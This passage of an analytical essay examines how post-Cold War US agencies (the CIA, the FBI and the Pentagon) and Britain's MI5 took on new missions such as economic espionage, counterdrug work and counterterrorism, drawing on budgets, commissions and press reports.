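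That pressure came largely from outside the agencies. Stansfield Turner, a former CIA director, asked the Senate Intelligence Committee why a country that spied for military security should not spy for economic security. The committee was considering when the government should aggressively gather information on foreign economic activity, and in the summer of 1992 its members met leading executives to discuss whether the agencies should share information with business. Kober noted that opinion at the meeting was divided but that there was considerable enthusiasm for economic espionage in general.

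Agreeing to spy for American companies would have won Gates a powerful ally in budget fights, when the agencies had few. The legal scholar Rascoff, writing in the University of Chicago Law Review, treats the rule against spying for private firms as evidence that an intelligence service can develop limits of its own. Gates also had practical reasons to refuse. Officials told Kober's sources that such spying would anger other countries, expose informants and force the government to choose which American company to help. Wilson expected agency executives to avoid these kinds of conflict and blame.

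Kober doubted that the line would hold. He argued that intelligence used to guide industrial policy would benefit whichever firms the policy favoured, and that companies would spend their energy courting officials. He also questioned the CIA's competence. As late as 1989, it had published an estimate that the Soviet economy was, by one measure, two-thirds the size of the American one. Finally, he warned that economic spying would make enemies of friendly democracies.

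This warning came true in Paris. On 26 January 1995 the French interior ministry apparently summoned the American ambassador, Pamela Harriman. It made a written request on 1 February that five Americans leave the country, and on 10 February it gave her an ultimatum. Le Monde broke the story on 22 February, and Dejevsky (1995), in *French expel Americans for spying*, believed the ministry had cooperated fully with the newspaper. The French believed that one of the five was the CIA's station chief. They accused the group of trying to recruit French officials to learn about politics, trade and advanced technology, and some of the allegations dated from the world trade talks of 1992 and 1993.

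French politics probably explains why the quarrel became public. The interior minister, Charles Pasqua, was in trouble over a telephone-tapping scandal, and his ally Edouard Balladur was running for president. But American sources confirmed the operation to the Los Angeles Times, and the paper's *Downplayed by CIA, Paris Incident Has Wide Impact* reported that at least part of the aim was to learn how firmly France would bargain over television and telecommunications. France wanted to restrict imports of American programmes. The French had identified a part-time CIA contract employee and followed her to four CIA officers at the embassy.

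The Los Angeles Times described this as, in effect, spying for Hollywood, but the spying did not break Gates's rule. Although Hollywood stood to gain from a better trade deal, a government's bargaining position is information for negotiators, and Time had reported in 1993 that American agencies routinely collected it. Under the rule, an agency could refuse to work for companies and still spy on an ally over television quotas.

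The CIA's effort to learn about television quotas, part of a new mission, damaged its work on several others. The agency suspended nearly all its operations in France, where it could gather information on terrorism, arms smuggling and the Middle East. Its inspector general opened an inquiry into whether officers had kept Harriman informed. A member of the Senate committee complained of learning about the operation only from the newspapers, and the New Republic reported that Germany had warned the CIA not to try the same thing there.

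By 1996 enthusiasm for economic intelligence had cooled. Analysts admitted to the Aspin-Brown Commission that about 95 percent of their economic analysis now came from open sources, and some of the officials who received it said they learned little from it. The Commission suggested that the agencies might reduce the effort. Only four years earlier, economics had made up 40 percent of a list of requirements. This reversal is roughly what one would expect if Kober was right about customers who do not pay.

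The Commission did want the agencies to keep reporting bribery. When they learned that a foreign competitor was paying bribes to win a contract over an American firm, they told the State and Commerce departments, whose officials could complain to the government concerned. Officials told the Commission little in public about individual cases, but advised it that American firms had won billions of dollars in contracts over three years as a result. Several friendly governments objected. Here too, the rule against working for companies was narrower than it sounded, because firms could benefit from the secrets without receiving them.

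### Protecting American firms

Protecting American firms fell mainly to the FBI. Economic espionage was one of seven issues on its National Security Threat List, according to *Operations Security*, a 1996 government handbook on protecting sensitive information. The list also covered allies, so the FBI could target French and Japanese officials.

In August 1990 Senator Bill Bradley, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he was not yet convinced that the threat was new or growing. He had asked the Director of Central Intelligence for cases and had received none that supported the public warnings. In April 1992 an official of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, told Congress that there was evidence of a real and growing problem, though he could not measure it.

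The 1993 quarrel with France gave the public a more concrete example. Before that year's Paris Air Show, the CIA warned American companies that French agents would try to steal their trade secrets. Time reported that Hughes Aircraft stayed away and that Pratt & Whitney left behind a new jet-engine nozzle it had planned to show. Claude Silberzahn, the head of the French foreign intelligence service, lost his job after the row. His own remarks seemed to support the accusation, since he said that espionage today was "essentially economic, scientific, technological and financial".

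*Operations Security* lists many more cases, involving France, Japan, Israel, South Korea and Germany. Some rest on court findings. In 1993, for example, a federal court in Boston found that the South Korean firm Iljin had stolen General Electric's methods for making synthetic diamonds. But the handbook mixes cases like this one, in which one company stole from another, with state spying. It also acknowledges that much of the press evidence was "anecdotal and repetitive", partly because companies did not like to admit that they were victims. It seems that foreign governments did steal American commercial secrets, and that nobody knew whether they were doing it more than before.

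Congress acted on this evidence by passing the Economic Espionage Act, which Clinton signed on 11 October 1996. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, had testified earlier that year in favour of such a law. The Act made it a federal crime to steal a trade secret for the benefit of a foreign government, with a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. A separate section covered theft for ordinary commercial gain, with a maximum of 10 years, so the law also applied to an American employee who took a formula to an American rival. Prosecutors had previously had to rely on general laws about fraud and stolen property, which were hard to apply to information.

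The FBI identified a threat, widened its own list of targets and then asked for a law, as the budget-seeking theory would predict. But independent witnesses also reported the harm, including companies that had lost money and a French spy chief. The powers the FBI obtained were also ordinary. Investigators had to gather evidence that would persuade a jury, which leaves less room for exaggeration than a secret briefing does.

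Defence against economic spying proved more durable than offensive economic spying. It had a criminal statute that is still in force, an agency that could make arrests, and victims with lobbyists. The intelligence agencies continued offensive economic spying for government officials, much as they had since the 1940s, and added reporting on bribery. The more ambitious plan, to make the agencies a research arm of American business, failed.

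### The FBI moves its spy catchers

While the FBI widened its list of foreign threats, it also took agents off foreign counterintelligence. In January 1992, it moved 300 of them to work on gangs and violent crime in 39 cities, as Attorney General William Barr explained in Stars and Stripes' *FBI shifting spy catchers to gang beat* (1992). Los Angeles and New York received 22 each, and Chicago's violent-crime squad grew from 43 to 61. Barr said that some of the spy services the agents had watched no longer existed, and that the administration would propose moving more agents in its next budget.

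Accounts differ on the agents' new work. The FBI said they were moved to investigate violent crime, while Sciolino wrote that more than 300 had been reassigned to work on drug trafficking and domestic problems. The two accounts overlap, because the gangs were suspects in a wave of drug killings. Time later reported that 425 agents left counterintelligence in 1992, a figure that may include the further transfers Barr had promised.

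There were good reasons to move them. Reported violent crime had risen 11 percent from 1989 to 1990 and another 5 percent in the first half of 1991. Meanwhile, officials from the former Warsaw Pact states had come to Washington to explain what their spies had been doing in the United States. FBI officials told Time in 1993 that the Russian service had since cut its American presence by a quarter and become more cautious, although the bureau's intelligence chief had seen no marked decline in early 1992. It was also an election year, and a crackdown on gangs was politically useful to an administration that had to explain how it was using the peace dividend.

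The bureau kept the 300 agents and gave them different work. The government could have saved money by cutting their counterintelligence posts, but nobody seems to have proposed that. Reusing an existing agency looks most sensible here, because the agents were already trained investigators and federal officers with the power of arrest, although the bureau lost the use of their knowledge of foreign spies when it moved them.

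*Growth in FBI Intelligence Officers Compared to Other Federal Staff* (2002), from TRAC at Syracuse University, lists 10,453 FBI special agents in 1992, 9,731 in 1994 and 11,585 in 1999. The bureau's total staff grew 11 percent between 1992 and 2000, while the federal civilian workforce shrank by about a fifth. Its intelligence officers increased from 224 to 1,027. An FBI official cited in NNBW's *Study* said that these were analysts, and that the bureau had also assigned more agents to espionage and terrorism. The retreat from national security work was therefore temporary, and the growth came several years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

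### Did the new missions pay?

The agencies' new missions did not prevent budget cuts, if that was their purpose. The Aspin-Brown Commission found that intelligence spending grew by 125 percent in real terms between 1980 and 1989. By 1996 it had fallen about 21 percent from that peak, which left it 80 percent above its 1980 level. The rest of the defence budget grew by 40 percent between 1980 and 1986, levelled off, and then fell about 31 percent, to 4 percent below its 1980 level.

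Gates told Congress that 58 percent of intelligence resources were devoted to the Soviet Union in 1980 and 50 percent in 1990. His April 1992 plan would cut the share for its successor states to 34 percent overall and to below 15 percent at the CIA. Multiplying these shares by the Commission's totals gives a rough picture of where the money went. Each total is set to 100 in 1980, and the last two rows add up to the first.

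| Real spending | 1980 | 1989 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intelligence | 100 | 225 | 180 |
| *Rest of the defence budget* | 100 | about 140 | 96 |
| Intelligence on the Soviet Union and its successors | 58 | about 112 | about 61 |
| Intelligence on everything else | 42 | about 112 | about 119 |

The calculation is crude because it applies the 1990 share to the 1989 total and assumes that the 34 percent Gates planned in 1992 still held in 1996. Even so, the pattern is clear enough that some error would not change it. Practically the whole cut came out of work on the former Soviet Union, where spending fell by almost half. Spending on everything else, including proliferation, drugs and economics, grew by perhaps 6 percent in seven years. The new missions brought in little new money, but they seem to have helped the agencies keep what they already spent on the rest of the world.

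These numbers also qualify Gates's argument to Congress that the agencies had never been sized for the Cold War. He said they had lost 40 percent of their people and half their money between 1967 and 1980, and that the rebuilding that followed owed more to their failure to foresee the Iranian revolution of 1979 than to the Soviet Union. Spending on other subjects did grow faster in the 1980s, but spending on the Soviet target also nearly doubled, which its falling share of the total concealed. An organisation that doubles its effort against a founding threat in one decade can expect to lose much of that effort when the threat recedes.

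The agencies did ask for more money, though their spending kept falling in real terms. Representative Dave McCurdy, chairman of the House intelligence committee, noted in April 1992 that the request for 1993, revised to reflect new requirements, was still as large as the one Bush had made in January, and larger than what Congress had approved the year before. In 1993 Gates's successor, James Woolsey, lobbied for another $900 million on top of about $28 billion, mainly to combine several satellite programmes, which would cost more at first and save money later. Senator Dennis DeConcini joked that he was "trying hard to believe" the argument that the agencies now needed more.

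Staff also fell, after Congress and the Bush administration agreed in 1991 to cut intelligence personnel by 17.5 percent by 1997. The agencies later extended the reductions to 2001, which would bring the total to about 24 percent, close to the one in four that Tenet recalled losing at the CIA. The cuts came to less than 3 percent a year, and the agencies made most of them by not replacing people who left. Intelligence fared better than the armed forces, but its staff cuts were about the same as those Clinton was asking for from the rest of the government. In 1996 the CIA was still 8 percent larger than in 1980 and the NSA 22 percent larger. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own service, was 80 percent larger, mostly because it had absorbed other offices and their staff.

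The Commission asked people who had taken part in the decisions why intelligence did better than the rest of defence. They said that a defence secretary usually began with what intelligence had received the year before and considered whether the whole defence budget was rising or falling. He then looked at the new proposals and settled on a figure that treated intelligence a little better than everything else. Over 16 years, those small preferences added up. New missions may have helped at the margin by being among those proposals. But secretaries had favoured intelligence in the same way when the Soviet Union was the main enemy, so the preference cannot have depended on finding a replacement.

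Military commanders also began to demand much more intelligence after the Gulf War of 1991, in which satellites had helped American forces hit distant targets precisely. They wanted to know where the enemy was at all times. Gates created an office at the CIA to work with them, and by 1996 Clinton had made support for military operations the agencies' highest priority. The Commission warned that this demand had no limit, because no amount of satellite coverage would show a commander everything.

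### "Relatively constant"

The Commission found that the core missions of American intelligence had "remained relatively constant", and it rejected the view that the agencies were looking for missions to justify their existence. It said that their priorities had shifted a long way from Cold War targets, but that they were still doing much the same kinds of work.

The people who reached this conclusion were not hostile to the agencies. *The Aspin-Brown Intelligence Inquiry* (Johnson, 2004), by Loch Johnson, a political scientist on the Commission's staff, describes how the Commission began. Its first chairman, the former defence secretary Les Aspin, had wanted an inquiry into intelligence failures after Somali fighters killed 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993. Senator John Warner, whose state of Virginia includes the CIA's headquarters, was worried by Moynihan's calls to abolish the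 agency and wanted to restore its morale after one of its officers, Aldrich Ames, turned out to be a Russian spy. They compromised on a joint panel, and at its first meeting Warner cautioned against cutting the intelligence budget. Nine of the 17 staff members had worked for intelligence agencies. DeConcini had predicted that the panel could help greatly if the agencies did not co-opt it.

That history is a reason to check the Commission's finding, but not a good reason to dismiss it. Whether the agencies' missions changed depends largely on how broadly they are defined. The Commission's list included support for diplomacy, military operations and defence planning. Almost no world event could have changed missions that general, since American diplomats will always want information about other countries. Spending did change. By Gates's own figures, the share that went on the threat the agencies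 were founded to counter fell from half to a third in about three years. The Commission was right that the agencies kept their broad purpose, but much of their daily work changed.

Congress had asked the Commission whether the resources for intelligence were seriously out of line with the country's needs, and the Commission acknowledged that it had "struggled to find a substantive standard" for answering. It considered using the size of the threat but rejected that standard because collectors who lose one target can usually move to another. This is often true of satellites and listening posts, but it is a worrying way to judge a budget, because even the disappearance of a threat that had taken half the money would never by itself prove that an agency was too large.

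Without a standard for judging the agencies' spending, nobody can show whether 80 percent above the 1980 level was excessive or necessary. The Commission's staff reviewed the spending plans for 1996 to 2001, looking for programmes that were left over from the Cold War or duplicated one another. They concluded that some reductions were possible without harming national security. The Commission would not say how large the cuts could be or where they could be made, and it added that the agencies might need most or all of the savings for other purposes.

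## How did the Pentagon justify its forces, and who sent it into the drug war?

The armed forces had the same problem as the intelligence agencies, with far more money at stake. For forty years American planners had decided how many divisions, ships and aircraft they needed by imagining a world war against the Soviet Union. When that war became implausible, they needed another basis for those numbers soon, because Congress wanted a peace dividend. Congress had also just assigned the Pentagon to search for drug smugglers at sea and in the air, a job most Pentagon leaders did not want.

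### The Base Force

Planning for smaller forces began before the Cold War ended. Jaffe (1993), in *The Development of the Base Force*, a study for the Joint Chiefs' history office, traced the change to 1987, when planners on the Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, began to argue that regional wars deserved more attention. They expected a tight budget to force a choice between preparing for a regional war and preparing for a global one. By the spring of 1988 they also thought a deliberate Soviet attack on Central Europe was unlikely.

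That autumn the staff's budget analysts talked to congressional aides and concluded that the defence budget would shrink by about 25 percent in real terms over five years. The defence secretary's office expected a 10 percent drop. The analysts began a "Quiet Study" of which forces to give up, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman, did not act on it. He thought reducing forces without a new strategy would invite further budget cuts.

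Colin Powell replaced Crowe in October 1989. On 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall opened, he gave the staff his notes on what he expected by 1994: a united Germany, no Warsaw Pact, no Soviet troops in Eastern Europe, and a Soviet Union turned into a federation or commonwealth. He developed these notes into the Base Force, the smallest force with which he thought the United States could still act as a superpower. It would cut the active forces from 2.1 million people to 1.6 million, the Army from 18 active divisions to 12, and the Navy from 551 ships to 450.

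The heads of the four services resisted Powell's plan. They had based their own plans on cuts of 2 percent a year, and one participant in a May 1990 meeting remembered the "pained look" on their faces as Powell spoke. General Alfred Gray of the Marine Corps argued that geography, not the Soviet Union, had always determined the size of his service, and he won 9,000 more marines than Powell had planned. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, and his policy chief, Paul Wolfowitz, objected that Powell was too hopeful about Moscow. Cheney accepted the plan after Wolfowitz's office showed how the government could halt the cuts if the Soviet Union became threatening again. President Bush announced it on 2 August 1990, the day after Iraqi forces began their attack on Kuwait (Washington time).

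Powell volunteered to cut his forces by a quarter, which no bureau head would do in Niskanen's model. He expected Congress to take the troops anyway and wanted to choose the stopping point himself. He picked the name Base Force to suggest the minimum the country could safely keep, but by August 1990 he conceded that budget pressure had made it the maximum. His behaviour fits a defensive kind of budget-seeking, in which an official gives up what he expects to lose to protect the rest. The service chiefs asked for more than they were likely to get, which was closer to what Niskanen predicted.

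Powell openly acknowledged that he had not based his numbers on a particular enemy. When two senior commanders asked for a strategy built on what their commands would need in war, he refused. He also rejected planning against specific threats, because nobody could predict where the country might have to fight. Budget analysts had settled on a force that the expected money would buy before Colonel Montgomery Meigs, a strategist, was assigned to check whether it could win regional wars. Meigs changed the mix of forces where he found gaps, but he had to stay under a ceiling of roughly 1.5 million people.

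### Two wars at once

Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, wanted to measure forces against actual opponents. In 1992 he proposed a different force, sized using a unit he called the "Desert Storm Equivalent", after the American-led campaign that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (1992) reported that Cheney, Powell and the service chiefs all thought his proposal was off track. Aspin became President Clinton's defence secretary in January 1993 and ordered the Bottom-Up Review that March.

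Clinton and Aspin announced their spending cuts before the review started. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is published by an association that supports the Air Force, the first analysis called for more forces than the budget could cover. Aspin then considered "win-hold-win", a plan to win one regional war while a smaller force held the line in a second until help arrived. Members of Congress and allied governments attacked the idea, and he replaced it with a requirement to win two major regional wars at nearly the same time. The Los Angeles Times (1993) gave the Persian Gulf and Korea as examples.

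Larson, Orletsky and Leuschner (2001), in *Balancing Strategy, Forces, and Resources*, a study for the research organisation RAND, found that when the requirement changed from one and a half wars to two, the review kept its original force plans with a few additions, such as more transport to move troops overseas. If nearly the same force could serve for either, the number of wars did not determine its size. The two-war standard was mainly a public justification for a force that the budget had already shaped.

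The table shows how the yardstick and the forces changed. The figures for 1993 and 1997 come from subtracting each review's planned cuts from the Base Force total.

| Plan | Active troops | What the forces were for |
|---|---|---|
| Late Cold War | 2.1 million | A world war against the Soviet Union |
| Base Force, 1990 | 1.6 million | Regional threats and the duties of a superpower |
| Bottom-Up Review, 1993 | about 1.44 million | Two regional wars at nearly the same time |
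| Quadrennial Defense Review, 1997 | about 1.38 million | Two regional wars, with more attention to smaller operations |

Troop numbers fell by about a third. The Aspin-Brown Commission found that real defence spending outside intelligence had fallen 31 percent by 1996. The Los Angeles Times reported in July 1993 that Clinton planned to reduce defence spending from $263.5 billion in fiscal 1994 to $254.2 billion in fiscal 1998, a cut even before adjusting for inflation.

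The Bottom-Up Review promised to save $104 billion compared with Bush's plans, but Larson and colleagues put the actual savings for 1994 to 1999 at about $15 billion. The armed forces also took on far more peacekeeping than the planners had allowed for. By some accounts, these operations eventually required as many troops as a major war would. The Pentagon paid for them partly by postponing purchases of new equipment.

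Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the review. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Why Aspins's 'Bottom-Up'. Defense Review Is a Charade* dismissed it as an excuse for cuts that Clinton had already chosen, while the Cato Institute thought it preserved the status quo. Both criticisms have some merit, because the budget did come first and it still paid for a very large force by any other country's standards.

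### Did the Pentagon choose its enemies?

The best-known account of this history as a search for enemies is *Rogue States and Nuclear Outlaws* (1995) by Michael Klare, who taught peace and security studies at Hampshire College. Klare argued that Powell and other military leaders wanted to keep forces close to their Cold War strength and needed opponents big enough to require them. Iraq, Iran, Libya, Syria and North Korea had large armies or an interest in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. American officials called them "rogue states" and, in Klare's view, promoted them as threats to take the Soviet Union's place.

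Some of the best evidence for Klare's argument comes from Jaffe, who wrote for the Joint Chiefs and had no wish to embarrass them. Her account shows that Powell chose a force and then asked his staff to justify it, and that senior officers discussed how to present the result. In August 1990 Powell's deputy worried that all the talk of a superpower would make the United States sound like the world's policeman, and two admirals preferred to speak of "fostering stability".

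The obvious reply to Klare is that Iraq did invade Kuwait, and the Joint Staff had seen the danger early. In the summer of 1989, while the Soviet threat still justified nearly the whole budget, its planners wanted to prepare for an Iraqi attack into the Arabian Peninsula instead of a Soviet invasion of Iran. Wolfowitz opposed them for months because he wanted regional planning to stay focused on the Soviet threat. If the Pentagon had been looking for a replacement enemy, its planners would probably not have needed to argue with their own civilian leaders about dropping the old one.

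North Korea was a real danger too. In 1992, international inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. In March 1993, the month Aspin ordered his review, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

The Pentagon based the size of its force on the need to fight Iraq and North Korea at the same time, but the danger from each country did not by itself establish that need. In the winter of 1990–91 the United States had more than 500,000 troops in the Gulf, and North Korea did not attack the South. Supporters of the two-war standard could answer that the remaining American forces had deterred it, which nobody can test. Iraq's army was also much weaker after its defeat. Klare was therefore right to question the standard, though wrong if he meant that the Pentagon had invented the threats. He also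 overstated the generals' role. A congressman developed the practice of using the Gulf War as a unit for measuring forces, and other members of Congress, along with allies, rejected the cheaper alternative to fighting two wars at once.

### The bomb designers

Scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories faced a narrower version of the same problem. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore had designed warheads and tested them underground for decades. Congress imposed a moratorium on testing in 1992, and the last American test took place that September. The laboratories proposed to maintain the existing warheads with supercomputers, powerful lasers and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Congress wrote this work, known as stockpile stewardship, into law in 1993, and it soon cost about $4.5 billion a year.

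Some of the designers also wanted to defend the Earth against asteroids. Congress had asked NASA to study the danger, and in January 1992 Los Alamos hosted a meeting on how to intercept an incoming asteroid. Weapons scientists there suggested nuclear explosives, an idea that Edward Teller, a founder of Livermore, promoted for years. Many astronomers thought it made more sense to find the asteroids first. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

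This looks like goal succession, since both proposals used skills the designers already had, and asteroids do occasionally hit the Earth. The government paid generously for stewardship, because it still owned thousands of warheads and wanted them to work, but for asteroids it mostly paid for telescopes. NASA first changed an asteroid's path in 2022, by crashing a spacecraft into it rather than using a bomb. Experts are likely to propose whatever they know how to do, but the sponsor decides whether to fund it.

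### Congress gives the Pentagon a drug mission

Congress passed the fiscal 1989 defence authorisation act in September 1988, before Gorbachev announced his troop cuts and more than a year before the Berlin Wall opened. The act made the Defense Department the single lead agency for detecting and tracking drug smugglers heading for the United States by air or sea. It also told the department to connect the government's anti-drug communications into one network and to pay for state plans to use the National Guard, the part-time force that state governors normally command. *Drug Control* (1991), from the General Accounting Office (GAO), explained that legislators were unhappy with the police agencies' slow progress and poor coordination.

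The department had been helping those agencies since 1981 with training, equipment and radar flights, but it did not want to do much more. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 prohibits the Army from enforcing civilian law in most circumstances, and the Pentagon applied the same rule to the Navy and Marines. Schnaubelt (1994) wrote in *Can the Military's Effectiveness in the Drug War Be Measured?* that military leaders thought the drug war unwinnable and feared it would distract troops from training for combat. In April 1988, GAO found that police officials did not want a significantly larger military role either.

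Members of Congress were impatient with these objections. Representative Larry Hopkins said that those who cared about the military would have to correct its priorities, and that the forces would have to "lace up their combat boots and get involved". The Pentagon resisted drug work much as J. Edgar Hoover did in Wilson's example, but Hoover managed to keep the FBI out of narcotics and the Pentagon did not manage to stay out.

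Congress then sent money faster than the department could use it. Congress appropriated $300 million for fiscal 1989, $450 million for 1990 and about $1.1 billion for 1991. Some of the first $300 million went into accounts for pay and running costs, although the department needed to buy equipment, and Congress did not approve the main transfer until ten months into the year. For 1990, Congress set aside $139.3 million for projects that the Pentagon had not requested. This is strong evidence that the demand came from Congress, because an agency that invents a mission does not usually receive projects it never proposed.

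Drug funding was also too small to make much difference to the defence budget. The programme cost about $1.1 billion in fiscal 1993, roughly 0.4 percent of what Clinton requested for the armed forces the following year.

On 18 September 1989 Cheney told his commanders that countering drugs was a high-priority national security mission and that he meant to use the department's resources for it wherever feasible. This was seven weeks before the Berlin Wall opened, so he can't have been replacing a lost enemy. Mabry (1993), in *Military Drug Interdiction in the Caribbean Basin*, argued that the end of the Soviet threat later removed the Pentagon's excuse for refusing most police work. It also gave the Pentagon a reason to comply, because the drug war offered an argument for keeping part of its budget.

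### Reluctance and opportunism

Some commanders did find anti-drug work attractive. General Maxwell Thurman, who ran the military command for Latin America, called the drug war "the only war we've got". The command for the Pacific asked for $195 million for it. Auditors later ruled out $152 million of this, or 78 percent, partly because it would have paid for things unrelated to drugs.

The same audit, which the department's inspector general completed in July 1991, found that the Pacific patrols were largely "ineffective". In the Washington Post report *Pacific War On Drugs Foundering*, Isikoff described a plan to spend $23 million a year on radar planes and warships that searched the ocean more or less at random. Police officers who sailed with the warships had boarded more than 200 ships without seizing any drugs or arresting anyone. The task force also concentrated on ships that carried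 bulky marijuana, although the CIA had advised the military to concentrate on heroin and cocaine, which usually crossed the Pacific on airliners or inside ordinary cargo.

A Pentagon official told Isikoff that the department had stopped the routine patrols months earlier. The auditors wanted to close the task force, but the Pacific Command refused, and the unit survived under a new name. The command had itself proposed the task force after the Joint Chiefs told it to plan for the new mission, so not every headquarters shared the reluctance of the Pentagon's leaders. Once an organisation gives a task an office, a commander and a budget line, some of its people have a reason to protect that task.

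Convenience also shaped the programme. The Department of Defense Inspector General's department-wide *Audit Report on DoD's Support to U.S. Drug Interdiction Efforts* (1991) found that the Atlantic Command had put its drug task force in Key West because it had a vacant, partly equipped building there. Most of the police agencies the task force was supposed to help had their regional offices in Miami, more than 190 miles away. Reusing the building saved time and money at the start, as the reuse explanation would predict, but made cooperation harder.

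The military needed the police to cooperate because it could find smugglers but could not arrest them. The Department of Defense Inspector General described one planned operation on the Mexican border that did not go ahead because a police agency had no money for overtime. By 1993 military surveillance could find more suspects than the police could catch, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (1993), so spending more on radar could not solve the shortage of police officers.

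### How would anyone know if it worked?

The Pentagon argued that Congress should not judge its anti-drug work by arrests, seizures or the street price of cocaine, and this objection was sound. It preferred to ask the police agencies whether its help was useful, and sent them questionnaires in November 1990. This was convenient for the Pentagon, because agencies that receive free flights and equipment have little reason to complain about them.

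For example, suppose smugglers send 400 tonnes of cocaine one year and the authorities seize 40. The next year smugglers send 600 tonnes and the authorities seize 48. Seizures have risen by a fifth, but the share caught has fallen from 10 percent to 8 percent, and 192 more tonnes have reached the market. Schnaubelt pointed out that seizures can also fall when the policy is succeeding, because good patrols may lead smugglers to give up.

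Prices are a better measure in principle, since successful patrols should make drugs more expensive. But smuggling accounts for only a small part of the retail price. According to Mabry, the RAND economist Peter Reuter estimated that even if every route except those over land became very risky, the retail price of cocaine would rise by only about 3 percent. Smugglers could also change their routes. Reuter and two colleagues had told the Pentagon in 1988, before Congress passed the act, that a large military effort was unlikely to reduce American drug use by much.

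GAO was harsher in 1993. It did not blame the military for the failure to stop cocaine, but it saw no results that justified the cost of military surveillance. Funding for that surveillance had risen by about 300 percent since 1989, and nobody had set measurable goals for it. Cocaine production had grown in the meantime, and the drug remained cheap and easy to buy.

The drug threat to the public was real, although the mission brought the public no real benefit. Cocaine and the violence around it had alarmed voters since the mid-1980s, and Congress wanted to be seen to act. Mabry suggested that patrols far from home suited politicians because they showed activity without inconveniencing voters. If he was right, poor results alone would not have ended the mission.

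### From the 1990s to 2026

The Pentagon took aircraft and ships away from drug work even after the money was flowing, which it would not have done if it had really wanted the mission. GAO's *Drug Control* (2000) reported that flying hours for drug missions in Latin America and the Caribbean fell by 68 percent between 1992 and 1999, and days at sea by 62 percent. The regional command complained that it could no longer respond quickly when smugglers changed their routes. The department is therefore best described as reluctant at first and accommodating later. Congress imposed the task, a few commands learned to benefit from it, and the leadership kept giving it a low priority.

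After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the department tried to give up much of its drug work. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, saw drugs mainly as a problem of demand at home and wanted the ships, aircraft and special forces for the war on terrorism. Members of Congress who supported the drug mission resisted. The 1988 duty to detect and track smugglers had become a permanent part of the United States Code, so the department could neglect it but could not drop it without the consent of Congress.

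Linking drugs to terrorism made the counterdrug task easier to keep, and powers that Congress created to fight drugs spread to other dangers. A provision of the fiscal 2004 defence authorisation act, which Congress later amended, now lets units with counterdrug money help other agencies against terrorists and organised criminals even when no drugs are involved. *Drug Interdiction and Counter-Drug Activities, Defense* (2026), the fiscal 2027 budget request from the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, described this help as a small part of the programme.

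Congress provided about $1.11 billion for the programme in fiscal 2025 and $1.15 billion in fiscal 2026, almost the same dollar amount as in 1991. Prices have more than doubled since then, so the programme's budget is less than half its former size in real terms. For 2027 the department asked for $918 million, and four-fifths of the reduction would come from military pay. The money pays for the hunt for smugglers, but also for five National Guard training schools and drug tests for the department's staff.

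The programme's effect is still unclear. The Department of War cited a provisional estimate of 71,542 American overdose deaths in the year to October 2025, about 17 percent fewer than the year before. Health officials attributed the decline to the overdose antidote naloxone, better access to treatment and changes in the drug supply, none of which is clearly the result of military patrols.

Officials now describe the mission in much more warlike terms. The 2026 budget request described drug trafficking as a form of invasion and the main Mexican cartels as terrorist organisations. In September 2025 American forces began destroying boats that the administration said were carrying drugs, killing people on board. The administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with the cartels, a claim that goes far beyond the 1988 act, under which the military found suspects and the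 police arrested them. This episode fits securitization better than anything in the Pentagon's drug work of the 1990s, because leaders described a crime problem as an attack on the country and used exceptional force against it. The pressure again came from elected politicians, but this time more from the president than from Congress.

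## How did British and German services gain new tasks in law?

British and German intelligence services often needed legal permission for new work, because they could enter a house or screen telephone calls only for purposes that the law allowed. In Britain, MI5 gained one task from a minister in 1992 and another from Parliament in 1996. In Germany, parliament added to the list of dangers for which the BND could screen international communications, and the Federal Constitutional Court later reviewed the additions.

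### MI5 takes the lead against the IRA

The Special Branch of London's Metropolitan Police had led intelligence work against Irish republican violence in Great Britain since 1883. MI5 led the work against Irish republicans overseas and against all other terrorism in Great Britain.

In early 1992 MI5 asked ministers for the rest. *SECURITY SERVICE TRIES TO EXPAND ITS ROLE* (Jenkins, 1992), which draws on a report in The Observer, says Stella Rimington led the campaign shortly before she became head of the service. Senior police officers doubted that MI5 would stop at the IRA, and one predicted, "If they get terrorism, drugs will be next."

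MI5 had a reasonable case for leading the work against the IRA at home, as it already did in continental Europe. On 7 February 1991 an IRA mortar bomb exploded on the Downing Street lawn during a cabinet meeting, and the prime minister, John Major, learned that half the cabinet could have died if it had landed ten feet closer. Andrew adds that MI5's successes against the IRA on the continent strengthened its case. On 10 April 1992, the day after a general election, two very large bombs exploded in London.

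Kenneth Clarke, the new Home Secretary, announced the transfer four weeks later. According to Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament, he argued that MI5 specialised in collecting and using this kind of intelligence. He called the police's lead an "accident of history" and said the change would bring the handling of republican terrorism into line with that of other kinds. He also said "political changes" had given MI5 the chance to put more resources into the work.

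That last reason was close to what MI5's critics were saying. Jenkins (1992), in *SECURITY SERVICE WINS BATTLE AGAINST POLICE*, wrote that MI5 wanted the lead because its traditional target had disappeared with communism, while IRA terrorism had not diminished. Clarke and the critics agreed that MI5 had people to spare, but disagreed about whether the transfer was a sensible use of those people or a way of rescuing MI5. It could have been both, as with the FBI agents who moved to gang cases that year.

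The police objected that MI5 could not arrest anyone and had little experience of preparing evidence for trial. They also recalled the Gulf War, when the government detained many Iraqis living in Britain because MI5 had recorded them as sympathetic to Saddam Hussein. Some turned out to be longstanding opponents of his regime.

In the House of Commons, Labour's Barry Sheerman said that Christopher Curwen, a former head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had reviewed the question in 1990 and 1991 and had both times advised against giving MI5 more than a limited and subordinate role. Clarke replied that a more recent report had examined the issue, but did not tell MPs what it recommended. When another MP asked whether the Metropolitan Police had agreed willingly, Clarke said only that he had discussed the matter with them and that everyone would work together.

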